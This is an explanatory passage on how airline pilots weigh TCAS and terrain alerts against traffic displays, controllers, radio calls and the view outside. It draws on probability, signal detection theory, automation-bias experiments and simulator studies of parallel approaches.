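# How pilots combine automated alerts with other information, and what that does to safety

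## What a cockpit alert tells a pilot and what else the pilot knows

A cockpit alerting system monitors one kind of hazard, such as another aircraft or rising ground, and warns the crew with a spoken message and a coloured symbol when that hazard comes too close. Airliners carry several such systems, and the crew always has other information too. Suppose an airliner is flying level at 8,000 feet towards an airport in hilly country when a loudspeaker calls "Climb, climb", giving the crew about 25 seconds to avoid a possible collision. The controller has just told them to descend to 6,000 feet. The traffic display shows another aircraft 1,400 feet below and climbing fast, and the chart shows a ridge ahead. Through the side window, the first officer can see a small white aeroplane that looks well below them. A minute ago, someone on the radio said he would level off at 7,000 feet.

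The call comes from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, the radio devices that identify aircraft to air traffic control. International rules require it on turbine aircraft with more than 19 passenger seats or a take-off weight above 5,700 kg. It is the last layer of protection, after airspace design and air traffic controllers, and is rarely needed to prevent a real collision. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) gives a rate for jet transports of one mid-air collision in 100 million flight hours, and *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives about one in 650 million. Better radar, procedures and training also contributed to that fall, so the two figures don't show how much of it was due to TCAS.

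### How TCAS produces a command

TCAS sends a radio interrogation up to once a second, and the transponder of each nearby aircraft replies. The delay before the reply gives the distance. A directional antenna gives a rough bearing, and the reply normally contains the altitude that the other aircraft's altimeter measures.

TCAS uses successive replies to compute how fast the distance is shrinking, then divides the distance by that rate. The result, called tau, is the estimated time to closest approach. John Morrel, an American scientist, proposed this measure in 1956, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic organisation. Using tau instead of distance alone means that a fast jet and a slow light aircraft both trigger the alert with the same time left to act. The thresholds vary with altitude. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, the first alert comes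 at 40 seconds and the second at 25, according to the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator. Two aircraft closing at 480 knots are 5.3 and 3.3 nautical miles apart at those times, and at 240 knots they are half as far apart. Aircraft that converge slowly can be very close while tau is still long, so TCAS also alerts at a fixed distance (0.55 nautical miles for the second alert in this altitude band). Vertical thresholds keep it from alerting about traffic far above or below.

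The first alert is the traffic advisory, in which a voice says "Traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft's symbol turns yellow. It contains no instruction to manoeuvre. The pilots should look for the aircraft and prepare for what may follow, and the FAA advises them not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone.

If the aircraft keep converging, TCAS issues the second alert, the resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or limit the vertical rate. Kuchar and Drumm describe how the software selects it in two steps. It first projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the other aircraft holds its present vertical rate, and picks the direction that leaves the larger gap at closest approach. It then picks the mildest command in that direction that still gives the required vertical separation, 400 feet in their example. Many resolution advisories therefore require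 very little of the pilot. According to FAA slides from a 2024 meeting, about a quarter of the resolution advisories in US monitoring were climb or descend commands, and about 55% were "Monitor vertical speed", which requires no change.

The wording of TCAS alerts has affected how pilots respond. An earlier version used the phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to tell pilots to climb or descend more slowly, but some climbed or descended faster instead. EUROCONTROL cites 15 such opposite responses in French airspace in 2004 and 2005. The current version, 7.1, replaces the phrase with "Level off, level off".

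All these projections rest on the assumption that the pilot responds after 5 seconds, then accelerates vertically at 0.25 g (a quarter of the acceleration of gravity) until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. For the airliner at 8,000 feet, which gets 25 seconds of warning, that leaves 20 seconds to manoeuvre. A quarter of g is about 8 feet per second per second, and 1,500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second, so the aircraft takes about 3 seconds to reach the target rate and moves about 40 feet vertically in that time. The remaining 17 seconds add about 420 feet, for a total of roughly 460 feet. If the pilot takes 10 seconds to react, the total falls to about 335 feet, and if the pilot spends 15 seconds searching for the white aeroplane, it falls to about 210 feet. TCAS can partly compensate for a slow response by strengthening the command to 2,500 feet per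 minute or reversing its direction, but the FAA expects pilots to respond to those later commands within 2.5 seconds and at 0.35 g.

When both aircraft carry working TCAS, the two units coordinate over a data link between their transponders. Usually one unit declares the threat a moment before the other, selects a direction and transmits it, and the second unit then selects the opposite direction. If both select the same direction at the same instant, the unit with the higher transponder address (a number unique to each aircraft) reverses its command.

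Near the ground, TCAS withdraws its commands in stages, partly because it has no information about terrain. According to the FAA, it issues no "Increase descent" command below 1,450 feet above the ground, no "Descend" command below 1,100 feet and no resolution advisories below 1,000 feet. Below 500 feet, it also stops announcing traffic advisories aloud. Pilots therefore get much less help from TCAS on final approach than in cruise.

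### Terrain warnings and ACAS X

Terrain warning systems cover that gap. The original, the ground proximity warning system (GPWS), warns when the aircraft's height above the ground directly beneath it is too small or shrinks too fast, so it gives little notice of steep ground ahead. The enhanced version (EGPWS, or TAWS as the general name) adds a stored map of terrain, locates the aircraft on it, usually by satellite navigation, and warns of high ground along the predicted path. A caution normally comes before the command "Pull up", although an aircraft close to the ground may get the command straight away. An error in the map or the computed position can cause a false warning or a missed one. Terrain warnings take priority over TCAS, which issues no resolution advisories during a "Pull up" warning or for 10 seconds after it.

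ACAS X, the successor family to TCAS, chooses commands from a computed table rather than hand-written if-then rules. According to Katz and colleagues, its designers describe an encounter by a few quantities (the difference in altitude, both vertical rates, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory). They assign a large penalty to a collision and smaller ones to issuing, strengthening or reversing a command. A computer then works backwards from the collision to find the expected penalty for each command in each situation, and the aircraft carries the resulting table. In flight, the software averages the table's entries over the positions the other aircraft might occupy, given sensor errors, and chooses the option with the lowest average penalty, which may be to issue no command. The optimisation treats pilot delay as a probability distribution, whereas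 TCAS assumes exactly 5 seconds.

For pilots, ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, differs little from TCAS. It issues nearly the same commands, but fewer of them. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, a 2022 paper from the United Nations aviation agency, reported simulations in which ACAS Xa cut the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20%. The European Commission (2025) aligned European rules with the amendment, though in April 2025 EUROCONTROL could not say when the first equipped aircraft would fly in Europe. An optional extension, ACAS Xo, is a rare example of an alerting system that uses what the pilot sees as an input. A crew that can see a neighbouring aircraft on a parallel approach may designate it, and the system then suppresses alerts about that aircraft only.

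### What else the crew has to go on

Charts show the terrain, obstacles, minimum safe altitudes and the route the crew intends to fly. They are weeks or months old, so they may not show new masts or closed runways, though mountains will hardly have changed. The usual problem is that the crew is wrong about where the aircraft is, and even an accurate chart won't protect a crew that is five miles from where it thinks it is. Charts also matter for traffic alerts, because many procedures are designed to keep aircraft clear of high ground and a resolution advisory may conflict with them.

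Of the pilot's other sources, the traffic display is the most closely related to TCAS, which makes it easy to overrate. It shows aircraft before any alert, using information that is only seconds old. It gives their relative altitude and marks those climbing or descending faster than 500 feet per minute with an arrow. But its bearings are inaccurate. In an FAA example, two aircraft converge at a right angle, but the display shows the other one approaching at 45 degrees. The FAA warns pilots against manoeuvring based on the display alone. ADS-B In equipment receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast and can locate them more accurately, provided they broadcast and their own navigation is correct.

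The traffic display can also fail at the same time as the alert. In September 2006 a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet collided over Brazil while flying toward each other at the same altitude. Both had TCAS, but the Embraer's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing, so the Boeing's TCAS could not detect the Embraer, and the Embraer's own TCAS had gone into standby. All 154 people on the Boeing died. A wrong altitude can likewise affect TCAS, the traffic display and the controller's screen together, because all three get it from the same transponder. A pilot who finds that they agree may be relying on a single altimeter.

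Weather radar shows rain, which neither TCAS nor a terrain warning system detects, so a climb command takes no account of a storm cell above the aircraft. The aircraft's own radar shows the rain ahead as it was seconds ago, though heavy rain can hide whatever lies behind it. Datalink images from ground radars cover far more sky, but they are minutes old or older, and a storm can move or grow in that time.

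The view outside has no delay and doesn't depend on other aircraft having transponders. It may be the only protection against a collision with a glider or ultralight that carries none. But a pilot may be watching the wrong aeroplane. Height is hard to judge against a hazy horizon, and a heavy aircraft flying level at low speed with its nose up can look as if it is climbing. EUROCONTROL adds that a pilot who sees a threat may still fail to avoid it, by seeing it too late or misjudging its motion. In 1978 an airliner and a Cessna collided over San Diego after the airliner's crew had accepted a clearance to keep the Cessna in sight and stay clear of it, an arrangement formally called visual separation.

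Controllers know the clearances and intentions of everyone they are talking to, which no sensor on the aircraft supplies. But their altitude data are older and coarser than those of TCAS, which works in steps of 25 feet, and they may not be in contact with the other aircraft. Their equipment does not necessarily show that a resolution advisory has sounded, so a controller can unknowingly order a descent while TCAS commands a climb. Once a crew reports the advisory, the FAA requires the controller to stop issuing instructions that contradict it.

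A pilot can also learn other pilots' intentions from their radio calls. "Levelling at 7,000" would explain why an aircraft climbing fast towards the airliner is no danger. TCAS projects the current climb forward in a straight line and cannot take the call into account. High vertical rates just before levelling off are among the most common causes of unwanted advisories. But the speaker may report the wrong position or not do what he said, the other aircraft may be on another frequency, and the listener may match the call to the wrong symbol on the traffic display.

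### A command or a piece of evidence

The crew in the opening example can treat "Climb, climb" as an order and pull the nose up, or they can treat it as one more report about the traffic and compare it with what they see through the window and hear on the radio. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) draws this distinction. Designers give some alerting systems what the paper calls an executive role, assuming that pilots will carry out the command quickly and precisely. Pilots who stop to check the command are instead using the system as an information source.

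Pritchett and Hansman saw three motives for checking. Pilots may fear that the system will fail, and since real collision threats are rare, they seldom see it succeed. They may think it lacks information they have. Or they may trust their own judgement more. Experience strengthens the first motive, because a conservative system produces many false alarms (alerts with no hazard behind them) and nuisance alerts (correct by the rules, but unneeded). The FAA rejects the term "nuisance alert" for resolution advisories, arguing that TCAS is then working as designed and that a crew may be unable to tell in time whether the threat is valid. That is a fair point about an individual alert, but pilots still learn what most alerts have meant.

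Pilots have good reasons to follow a TCAS resolution advisory. Time is short, TCAS has better altitude data than the controller, and people judge height badly by eye. The advisory may also be coordinated with one given to the other crew, so a pilot who descends when told to climb may meet an aircraft that is descending as instructed. EUROCONTROL reports that both aircraft receive an advisory in only 16% of encounters, but a crew can hardly tell in the moment whether the other aircraft has received one.

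Pilots have reason to use judgement because TCAS cannot observe weather, terrain, aircraft without transponders or the controller's instructions. Kuchar and Drumm give this as a major reason why regulators certify it only as an advisory system and leave the final decision to the pilot. The FAA wants an "instinctive, immediate reaction", but it allows exceptions when the manoeuvre would endanger the flight, or when the crew has no doubt that the aircraft in sight is the one that triggered the alert and that it poses no collision hazard. Pilots have to weigh evidence to know whether an exception applies, so they cannot follow the rule purely by reflex. Under the rule, the crew in the opening example should clearly climb, because the controller's instruction to descend does not override the advisory and nobody can be sure about the white aeroplane.

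Whether crews do this matters for any estimate of an alert's value. Engineers can test the logic of TCAS exhaustively, but Pritchett and Hansman point out that nobody can predict with the same certainty how pilots will reconcile its commands with their own judgement. Compliance figures (the share of cases in which pilots do what the alert commands, as each study defines it) don't remove this uncertainty, because a pilot who complied may still have spent several seconds checking first.

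The cases that follow test the claim that an alert's effect on safety can't be determined from the alerting system alone, because it depends on when pilots follow the alert, and that depends on what else they see and hear. The claim would be wrong if pilots nearly always complied in time, and true but unimportant if their departures from the command rarely changed the outcome. In either case, the equipment's specification would be a good enough guide. The accidents and experiments provide evidence about how pilots weigh an alert against other information. The risk calculations provide evidence about how much pilots' choices change the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it.

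## How an alert should be weighed with other evidence

Probability theory has a standard rule for combining an alert with other evidence. The pilot starts with the prior odds, which are the probability that a hazard exists divided by the probability that it doesn't, before any evidence comes in. Each piece of evidence, including the alert, multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hazard exists divided by the probability of seeing it if the hazard doesn't. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

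Whether to act on the result depends on the loss each mistake would cause. If the hazard has probability p, missing it causes a loss of M and responding needlessly causes a loss of N, then doing nothing has an expected loss of p × M. Responding has an expected loss of (1 − p) × N, assuming the response always removes a real hazard. Responding therefore has the lower expected loss when p is greater than N / (N + M).

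### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers. A hazard is present in 1 of every 1,000 situations. The alert sounds in 95% of situations with a hazard (its hit rate) and 5% of those without one (its false alarm rate). In 100,000 situations, 100 contain a hazard, and the alert sounds in 95 of them. The other 99,900 produce 4,995 false alarms. Only 95 of the 5,090 alerts are genuine, so the probability of a hazard after an alert is about 1.9%. Equivalently, the alert multiplies the odds of a hazard by 19 (0.95/0.05), from 1 to 999 to 19 to 999. When hazards are this rare, the probability that an alert is genuine is far below the 95% hit rate, although the two are easy to confuse.

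Now the pilot looks outside and sees nothing. Suppose the probability of seeing nothing is 0.6 if the hazard is real, because aircraft are hard to spot, and 0.95 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63, and the probability of a hazard falls to about 1.2%. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless manoeuvre, the threshold for acting is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The probability of a hazard is still above that threshold, so the pilot should follow the alert, even though almost 99 in 100 such alerts will be false.

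In this example, the empty view would change the decision only if a miss were between about 53 and 83 times as bad as a needless manoeuvre. Below that range, the alert alone doesn't justify a response, and above it, a response is justified despite the empty view. If a miss were 1,000 times as bad, it would take seven independent looks, all equally reliable and all finding nothing, to bring the probability below the threshold for responding.

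The threshold also happens to be almost exactly the prior probability of 0.1%, so a pilot with no alerting system would be nearly indifferent about manoeuvring in each of these situations. With the system, silence lowers the probability of a hazard to about 0.005%, so the pilot can carry on, and much of the value of a good alerting system comes from this reassurance.

The formula oversimplifies by treating the harm from a wrong decision as constant. A needless climb in open sky does little harm, but a needless descent near a ridge may be dangerous. The formula also ignores the time it takes to gather evidence, and every second a pilot spends looking leaves less time for the manoeuvre.

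### Evidence that is not independent

Multiplying likelihood ratios gives the right answer only if the sources err independently. Suppose the controller also reports a conflict, and the controller's screen has the same hit and false alarm rates as the alert. Multiplying by 19 a second time would raise the probability from 1.9% to about 27%. But the screen and TCAS both use the altitude reported by the transponder, so if a faulty altimeter caused the alert, it will probably produce the same false conflict on the screen.

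The correct second factor is the probability of the controller's report when the alert has sounded and the hazard is real, divided by the probability of that report when the alert has sounded and there is no hazard. If the screen always agrees with the alert, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the probability of a real hazard stays at 1.9%. In practice, the controller also knows both aircraft's clearances, so the right figure is between 1.9% and 27%.

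A sighting raises a different problem, because the pilot may be watching the wrong aircraft. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pilot watching the right aircraft judges it clear in 2% of real hazards and 90% of harmless situations. That judgment has a likelihood ratio of about 1/45. It would lower the probability of a hazard after an alert from 1.9% to about 0.04%, which is below the 0.1% threshold, so the pilot could reasonably ignore the alert.

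If in 3 cases out of 10 the pilot is watching a different, harmless aircraft, which looks clear 90% of the time whether or not the hazard is real, the probability of a reassuring sighting during a real hazard rises from 2% to about 28%. The likelihood ratio weakens to about 1/3, and the probability of a hazard is then about 0.6%, high enough that the pilot should follow the alert after all. With these numbers, the sighting justifies ignoring the alert only if the chance of having picked the wrong aircraft is below about 3%. The FAA's exception requires the crew to have no doubt about which aircraft triggered the advisory, and the calculation supports a rule nearly that strict.

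### A person and an alarm as one detector

Few pilots could do these sums in flight, so it matters how close they come to the result without them. Much of the research on this uses signal detection theory, which describes how a person or a device separates real events from background noise. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, list two of its advantages: it measures accuracy (how well the detector tells events from noise) separately from bias (how readily it reports an event), and it applies equally to a human, a machine or the two working together.

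The separation matters because a designer can change an alert's bias without improving its accuracy. Suppose the designer of the invented alert keeps the same sensors but lowers the threshold so that it catches 99% of hazards instead of 95%. If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, as the standard version of the theory assumes, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 17%. Each alert then gives the pilot less reason to act, because its likelihood ratio falls from 19 to about 6, and each genuine alert comes with about 170 false ones instead of 53.

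The standard theory also requires every situation to be either a hazard or not, but two aircraft passing 600 feet apart don't fit easily into either class. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed a fuzzy version in which an event can be a hazard to any degree between 0 and 1, which suits nuisance alerts better than a plain yes or no.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied signal detection theory to what they called the alerted monitor, with flight decks as one example. An automated subsystem uses preset rules to decide whether to sound an alarm. When it sounds, a person examines the evidence and decides whether to accept the alarm. Their analysis showed that the alarm threshold that works best for the subsystem alone is generally not the best for the subsystem and person together, because frequent false alarms use up the person's limited attention. An engineer who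 tests an alert without a pilot may therefore choose the wrong threshold.

In 2004, the engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer divided a person's dependence on a warning system into compliance, which is acting when the alert sounds, and reliance, which is carrying on as normal when it is silent. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, since they make a sounding alert less informative, and missed hazards should mainly reduce reliance. A crew used to false terrain warnings might therefore respond slowly to the next one but still trust the system when it is silent. But Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found in 2007 that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. A designer who accepts extra false alarms to catch a few more hazards may lose some of the gain because crews respond more slowly or not at all.

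Some distrust of an imperfect aid is reasonable, but *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* notes that users tend to disregard such aids even when the advice would help. It compares people's performance with models that range from perfectly efficient to very inefficient.

Combining an alert with a person's own judgement can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how it is done. Suppose hazards and harmless situations are equally common, a person alone is right 77% of the time, and the alert alone is right 95% of the time. If both the alert and the person's judgement come with a level of confidence, and the person combines them perfectly, accuracy rises to about 96%. If the alert only sounds or stays silent, perfect combination improves on the alert alone by about a quarter of a percentage point. If the person instead chooses at random between the alert and their own judgement in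 each case, accuracy drops to 86%.

When a pilot's own evidence is weak, weighing it against a good alert can improve the decision only slightly, and weighing it badly can make the decision much worse. Pilots have much better reason to use their own judgement when they have strong evidence that the alerting system lacks.

### Automation bias

People also make the opposite mistake and follow an automated system when better evidence contradicts it. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) uses the term in its title for errors people make when they treat an automated cue as a substitute for looking for information themselves. It distinguishes commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong prompt, from omission errors, in which a person misses an event because the automation didn't announce it. In Meyer's terms, commission errors are misplaced compliance and omission errors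 are misplaced reliance.

The clearest measurements come from an experiment described in *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s. In it, 80 undergraduates performed simplified flying tasks on a computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft symbol passed a waypoint on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid could be wrong. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave six recommendations that the gauges or map contradicted.

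On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. By the odds rule, they should have followed none, because an infallible gauge in its normal range reduces the odds of a real event to zero, whatever the aid recommends.

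Even so, the aided group did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for the unaided group. It gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. If the students had behaved the same way with a worse aid, the aid would have lowered their overall accuracy only if it failed on more than about a fifth of all events. This comparison treats all errors as equally serious, which would be a poor assumption on a flight deck, where one missed event can matter more than hundreds of routine ones.

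The students may have ignored the gauges because they never looked at them, or because they looked but gave the computer more weight. To test this, Skitka had 70 students read a scenario that told them what both the computer and the gauges showed. In the scenario, they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students then made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, each with a different combination of distance to the nearest airport and stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges.

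When students were shown how reliable each source was, most followed the more reliable one. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), the average was 0.01, though one cluster of students leaned moderately towards the gauges and another towards the computer. Skitka concluded that commission errors come mainly from failing to check. The scenario was easy because nobody had to estimate a reliability or decide in a hurry, but it suggests that people can weigh sources sensibly once they have taken in the evidence.

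Getting people to check an aid's directives was difficult in another of Skitka's experiments, in which 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Some were told they must verify the directives, and half saw the word "Verify" with every directive. Neither the instructions, the prompt nor a second crew member significantly reduced errors. The only measure that helped was training that explained the two kinds of error and how to prevent them. Students with that training followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but the training had no effect on omission errors.

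Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a simulator study in which professional pilots made a similar mistake. They flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded them that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. During the flight, the engine monitoring system displayed a false fire message, and "virtually all" of the pilots shut the engine down. Afterwards, the pilots wrote that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

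Their answers make it hard to defend the shutdowns as a deliberate choice to risk acting on a false alarm rather than ignore a real fire. Aviation Today suggests that self-doubt may have contributed, since a pilot may assume he has missed something before he assumes the computer is wrong. It also cites a separate study in which 75% of crews with an automatic sensing system shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

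These results seem to conflict with Pritchett and Hansman's concern about pilots who hold back from following a command so they can check it. The scenario study may explain why. In the automation bias experiments, people had to look for evidence against the computer, and many didn't. A pilot with a traffic display or another aircraft in view may already have contrary evidence when the command sounds, as in the simulator experiments on parallel approaches. If so, the same pilot could follow a false fire message too readily and a collision warning too reluctantly.

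### Measuring the weights people use

Counting errors doesn't show how much weight a person gave to each source. The lens model, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, is a way of measuring that. It uses two equations with the same cues in both. For a possible collision, the cues might be the other aircraft's distance, closing speed and relative altitude:

True state = b₁ × cue 1 + b₂ × cue 2 + … + error

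Person's judgement = w₁ × cue 1 + w₂ × cue 2 + … + error

A researcher collects many of a person's judgements, finds out what was true in each case, and uses regression to estimate how much weight each cue has in predicting the truth and in predicting the person's judgement. If closing speed has a large weight in predicting the truth but a small one in predicting the judgement, the person is neglecting it.

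*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (2013) gives an example from medicine. Physicians looked at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease and estimated how long each would survive. The correlation between their estimates and the actual survival times is called achievement. The lens model equation breaks achievement into parts, and if the small part that the cue weights don't explain is left out, it reads:

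Achievement = predictability × knowledge × consistency

Predictability is how closely the best weighting of the cues tracks the truth. Knowledge is how well the person's weights match the best ones, and consistency is how steadily the person applies them. Achievement is the product of the three, so with invented values of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, it is about 0.68. Perfect knowledge would raise it only to 0.72, but perfect consistency would raise it to about 0.86.

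*Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* (2025) reports that in lens model research, inconsistency usually limits the quality of human judgement more than systematic bias does. This is an argument for a fixed rule such as "follow the resolution advisory". A skilled pilot may weigh the evidence about right on average but differently on two similar occasions, and a rule removes much of that variation. The argument is weaker when the pilot has a strong cue that the rule ignores.

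The weights in the regression version of the model don't show when a person took in each cue or when they had seen enough to decide, which is an important gap for cockpit use. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (2026) proposes a diffusion lens model that describes the process of judgement more directly. In diffusion models generally, evidence accumulates over time until it reaches a threshold and triggers a choice. A pilot with 25 seconds to respond faces this kind of decision, and two pilots with identical weights could still differ in how long they wait.

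Researchers can also use the lens model to compare a person with an alerting system, by treating the system as a second judge that receives the same cues. *Measuring the fit between human judgments and automated alerting algorithms* (2003) used data from an earlier experiment on detecting aircraft collisions to compare people's judgements with those of several possible alerting algorithms, and identified features that they did and didn't share. Where a pilot's judgement differs from the system's, the pilot may find an alert puzzling even when both have the same information.

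Bass and Pritchett (2008), in *Human-Automated Judge Learning*, turned the comparison into a three-phase experimental method and tried it on a simplified task of predicting conflicts between aircraft. In the first phase, people make judgements without help. In the second, they give their own judgement, see the automation's, and then give a final one. In the third, they try to predict the automation's judgement.

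The middle phase measures how people weigh the automated judge's estimates against their own. Suppose a person puts the probability of a conflict at 20%, the automation puts it at 80%, and the person settles on 65%. The first two estimates differ by 60 points, and the person moved 45 points, or three quarters of the way, towards the automation's. Bass and Pritchett call the difference "conflict" and the movement "compromise", and they measure both over many judgements. They also track "adaptation", which is how the person's initial estimates shift towards the automation's over time.

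In their experiment, participants learned from the automation over time, and those who judged better on their own were better at predicting its judgements. Showing participants how the automation reached its judgements changed both conflict and compromise. An earlier version of the work, Bass and Pritchett's *Human-Automated Judgment Learning* (2002), found that participants thought their judgements were closer to the automation's than they were. A pilot with the same misconception would expect an alert to agree with his own view of the traffic, and might suspect a fault when it didn't.

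Displays can help with part of this. Bass, Baumgart and Shepley (2013), in *The Effect of Information Analysis Automation Display Content on Human Judgment Performance*, gave people a similar conflict prediction task in which both they and the automation worked from noisy sensor data. With the automation's help, participants who were shown the variability of the data made better judgements than those who saw only the automation's estimate of the probability of a conflict.

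## Simulator experiments with collision alerts and traffic displays

In a simulator, researchers can vary the traffic display and the collision alert independently. The most detailed experiments of this kind, run by Amy Pritchett and John Hansman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1990s, simulated aircraft landing side by side on parallel runways.

In clear weather, crews on parallel approaches can watch each other. In cloud they can't, and at the time a controller with ordinary radar could run two independent streams of landing aircraft only if the runways were at least 4,300 feet apart. Closer spacing would reduce delays in bad weather, but it leaves little time to respond to a blunder, in which one aircraft leaves its approach path and heads towards the other. In a fast blunder, the sideways gap can shrink by 200 feet per second, so aircraft on paths 2,000 feet apart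 could meet in about 10 seconds. A pilot who took 5 seconds to check an alert would use half that time.

### Compliance on parallel approaches

In *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches*, Pritchett and Hansman (1997) had 18 airline pilots each fly 36 approaches in a simulator that handled roughly like a Boeing 737. On average, the pilots had 15,200 flight hours and had received seven resolution advisories in real flights. The runways were 4,300 feet apart, and simulated cloud blocked the outside view. On every approach, the neighbouring aircraft strayed towards the pilot's own, and in two thirds of cases it would have passed within 500 feet if nobody had reacted. The experimenters told the pilots to avoid it by the safest means possible. On two thirds of the approaches, a TCAS modified to keep working down to the runway issued commands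 to climb or descend; on the rest, the pilots had only the traffic display.

In this experiment, a pilot complied if the aircraft's vertical path matched or exceeded the one TCAS assumes, even if the pilot also turned. Pilots failed to comply on 155 of 382 approaches, or about 40%. When TCAS gave no commands, they flew what it would have commanded on only 46 of 187 approaches, or 25%. The commands clearly influenced the pilots, but most pilots would not have flown the commanded maneuvers unprompted.

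Slow reactions explain only part of the non-compliance. Two thirds of the pilots' responses came within the 5 seconds that TCAS allows, but in 39% of those the pilot flew a different manoeuvre from the one commanded. By these figures, about 60% of the non-compliant responses came from pilots who had reacted in time. TCAS commands only vertical manoeuvres, but pilots turned on 68% of approaches, and more often when they didn't comply. Pritchett and Hansman suggest that a pilot who had started a turn may have felt that the climb or descent was no longer necessary.

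The aircraft came within 500 feet of each other on 4% of approaches and within 1,000 feet on 20%, according to Pritchett and Hansman (1997), a shorter conference paper of the same title. Close passes were more common when pilots didn't comply, but the evidence that non-compliance caused them is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. For passes within 500 feet, the difference was statistically significant only between the two extremes: pilots who saw the command and followed it, and pilots who saw no command and flew something else. Compliance also varied with the type of blunder, which may explain some of the difference.

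The evidence is firmer that pilots who saw the TCAS command but didn't follow it properly still came within 1,000 feet of another aircraft less often than pilots who saw no command. The alert was useful as a warning even to pilots who rejected its instruction. Engineers who assume that a pilot who doesn't comply gets no benefit from TCAS would underestimate its value in encounters like these.

The experiment also compared four traffic displays. The simplest copied the ordinary TCAS display. The others added the neighbouring aircraft's approach path, a view of the traffic on the pilot's main flight instrument, or both. The pilots preferred the display with both to the ordinary one by 11 to 1, and 17 of the 18 said the approach path helped them see whether the other aircraft was straying. But they complied with TCAS commands less often when using the new displays, and near-misses were more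 frequent. They still preferred flying with the commands to flying without them, by 4 to 1. The alerting logic was the same throughout, so the difference in compliance must have come from the other information the pilots could see.

### How people judge a blunder without an alert

Pritchett and Hansman ran a second experiment, without alerts, to find out what the pilots might have been comparing the command with. Nineteen people watched a traffic display and pressed a button when they thought the aircraft on the parallel approach was coming at them. Two were airline pilots and 11 were students who had never flown.

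On average, they reacted when the other aircraft was 1,346 feet to the side, whether it was closing quickly or slowly. Their reactions ranged from 34 seconds before the closest approach to 13 seconds after it. They seem to have judged by position alone, whereas TCAS relies mainly on the estimated time left. In fast blunders, 42% of the reactions came too late for any of the six available avoidance manoeuvres to work.

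Better information about the other aircraft's movement didn't help. Some displays showed its heading, and others also drew its projected path for the next 15 seconds, but people kept reacting to its position. Of the manoeuvres they chose, 91% were turns away from the other aircraft, with or without a climb.

Someone who judges traffic this way will often disagree with TCAS. An alert about a fast intruder will seem premature because the intruder still looks far away, and an instruction to climb straight ahead will seem odd when turning seems the obvious response. That would explain why pilots in the first experiment reacted promptly but flew a different maneuver from the one TCAS instructed. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because most participants in the second experiment were not pilots.

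### When the display agrees with the alert

Pritchett and Hansman then tested whether people would react closer to the time of an alert if the display showed the rule that triggered it. None of the twelve participants were airline crew. Three were flight instructors, six had some flying experience and three were students with no flying experience.

Each person completed 36 runs on a part-task simulator, which reproduces only some of a pilot's work. Their main task was to keep the wings level in turbulence, using a sidestick that had no effect on the aircraft's path. They also watched the traffic display and pressed one button if the other aircraft's deviation required an avoidance manoeuvre, or another if it didn't. In some runs an alert sounded, but they were free to use their own judgement. After each run they rated how certain they were and how well timed any alert had been. A computer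 calculated how close the two aircraft would have come if a climbing turn had begun when the person reacted.

The alerts followed one of two rules. A fixed-distance rule triggered when the other aircraft came within 1,350 feet to the side, which is about where people had reacted on their own. A probability rule, developed at MIT, triggered when the other aircraft reached a position from which the chance of a collision was 1 in 1,000 even if the pilot climbed and turned away. That position depends on the other aircraft's heading, bank and speed, so the two rules triggered at different moments in the two hazardous blunders:

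| Alert rule | Slow blunder | Fast blunder |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance | 1,350 feet to the side, 22 seconds before collision | 1,350 feet to the side, 9 seconds before collision |
| Probability | 960 feet to the side, 17 seconds before collision | 1,780 feet to the side, 12 seconds before collision |

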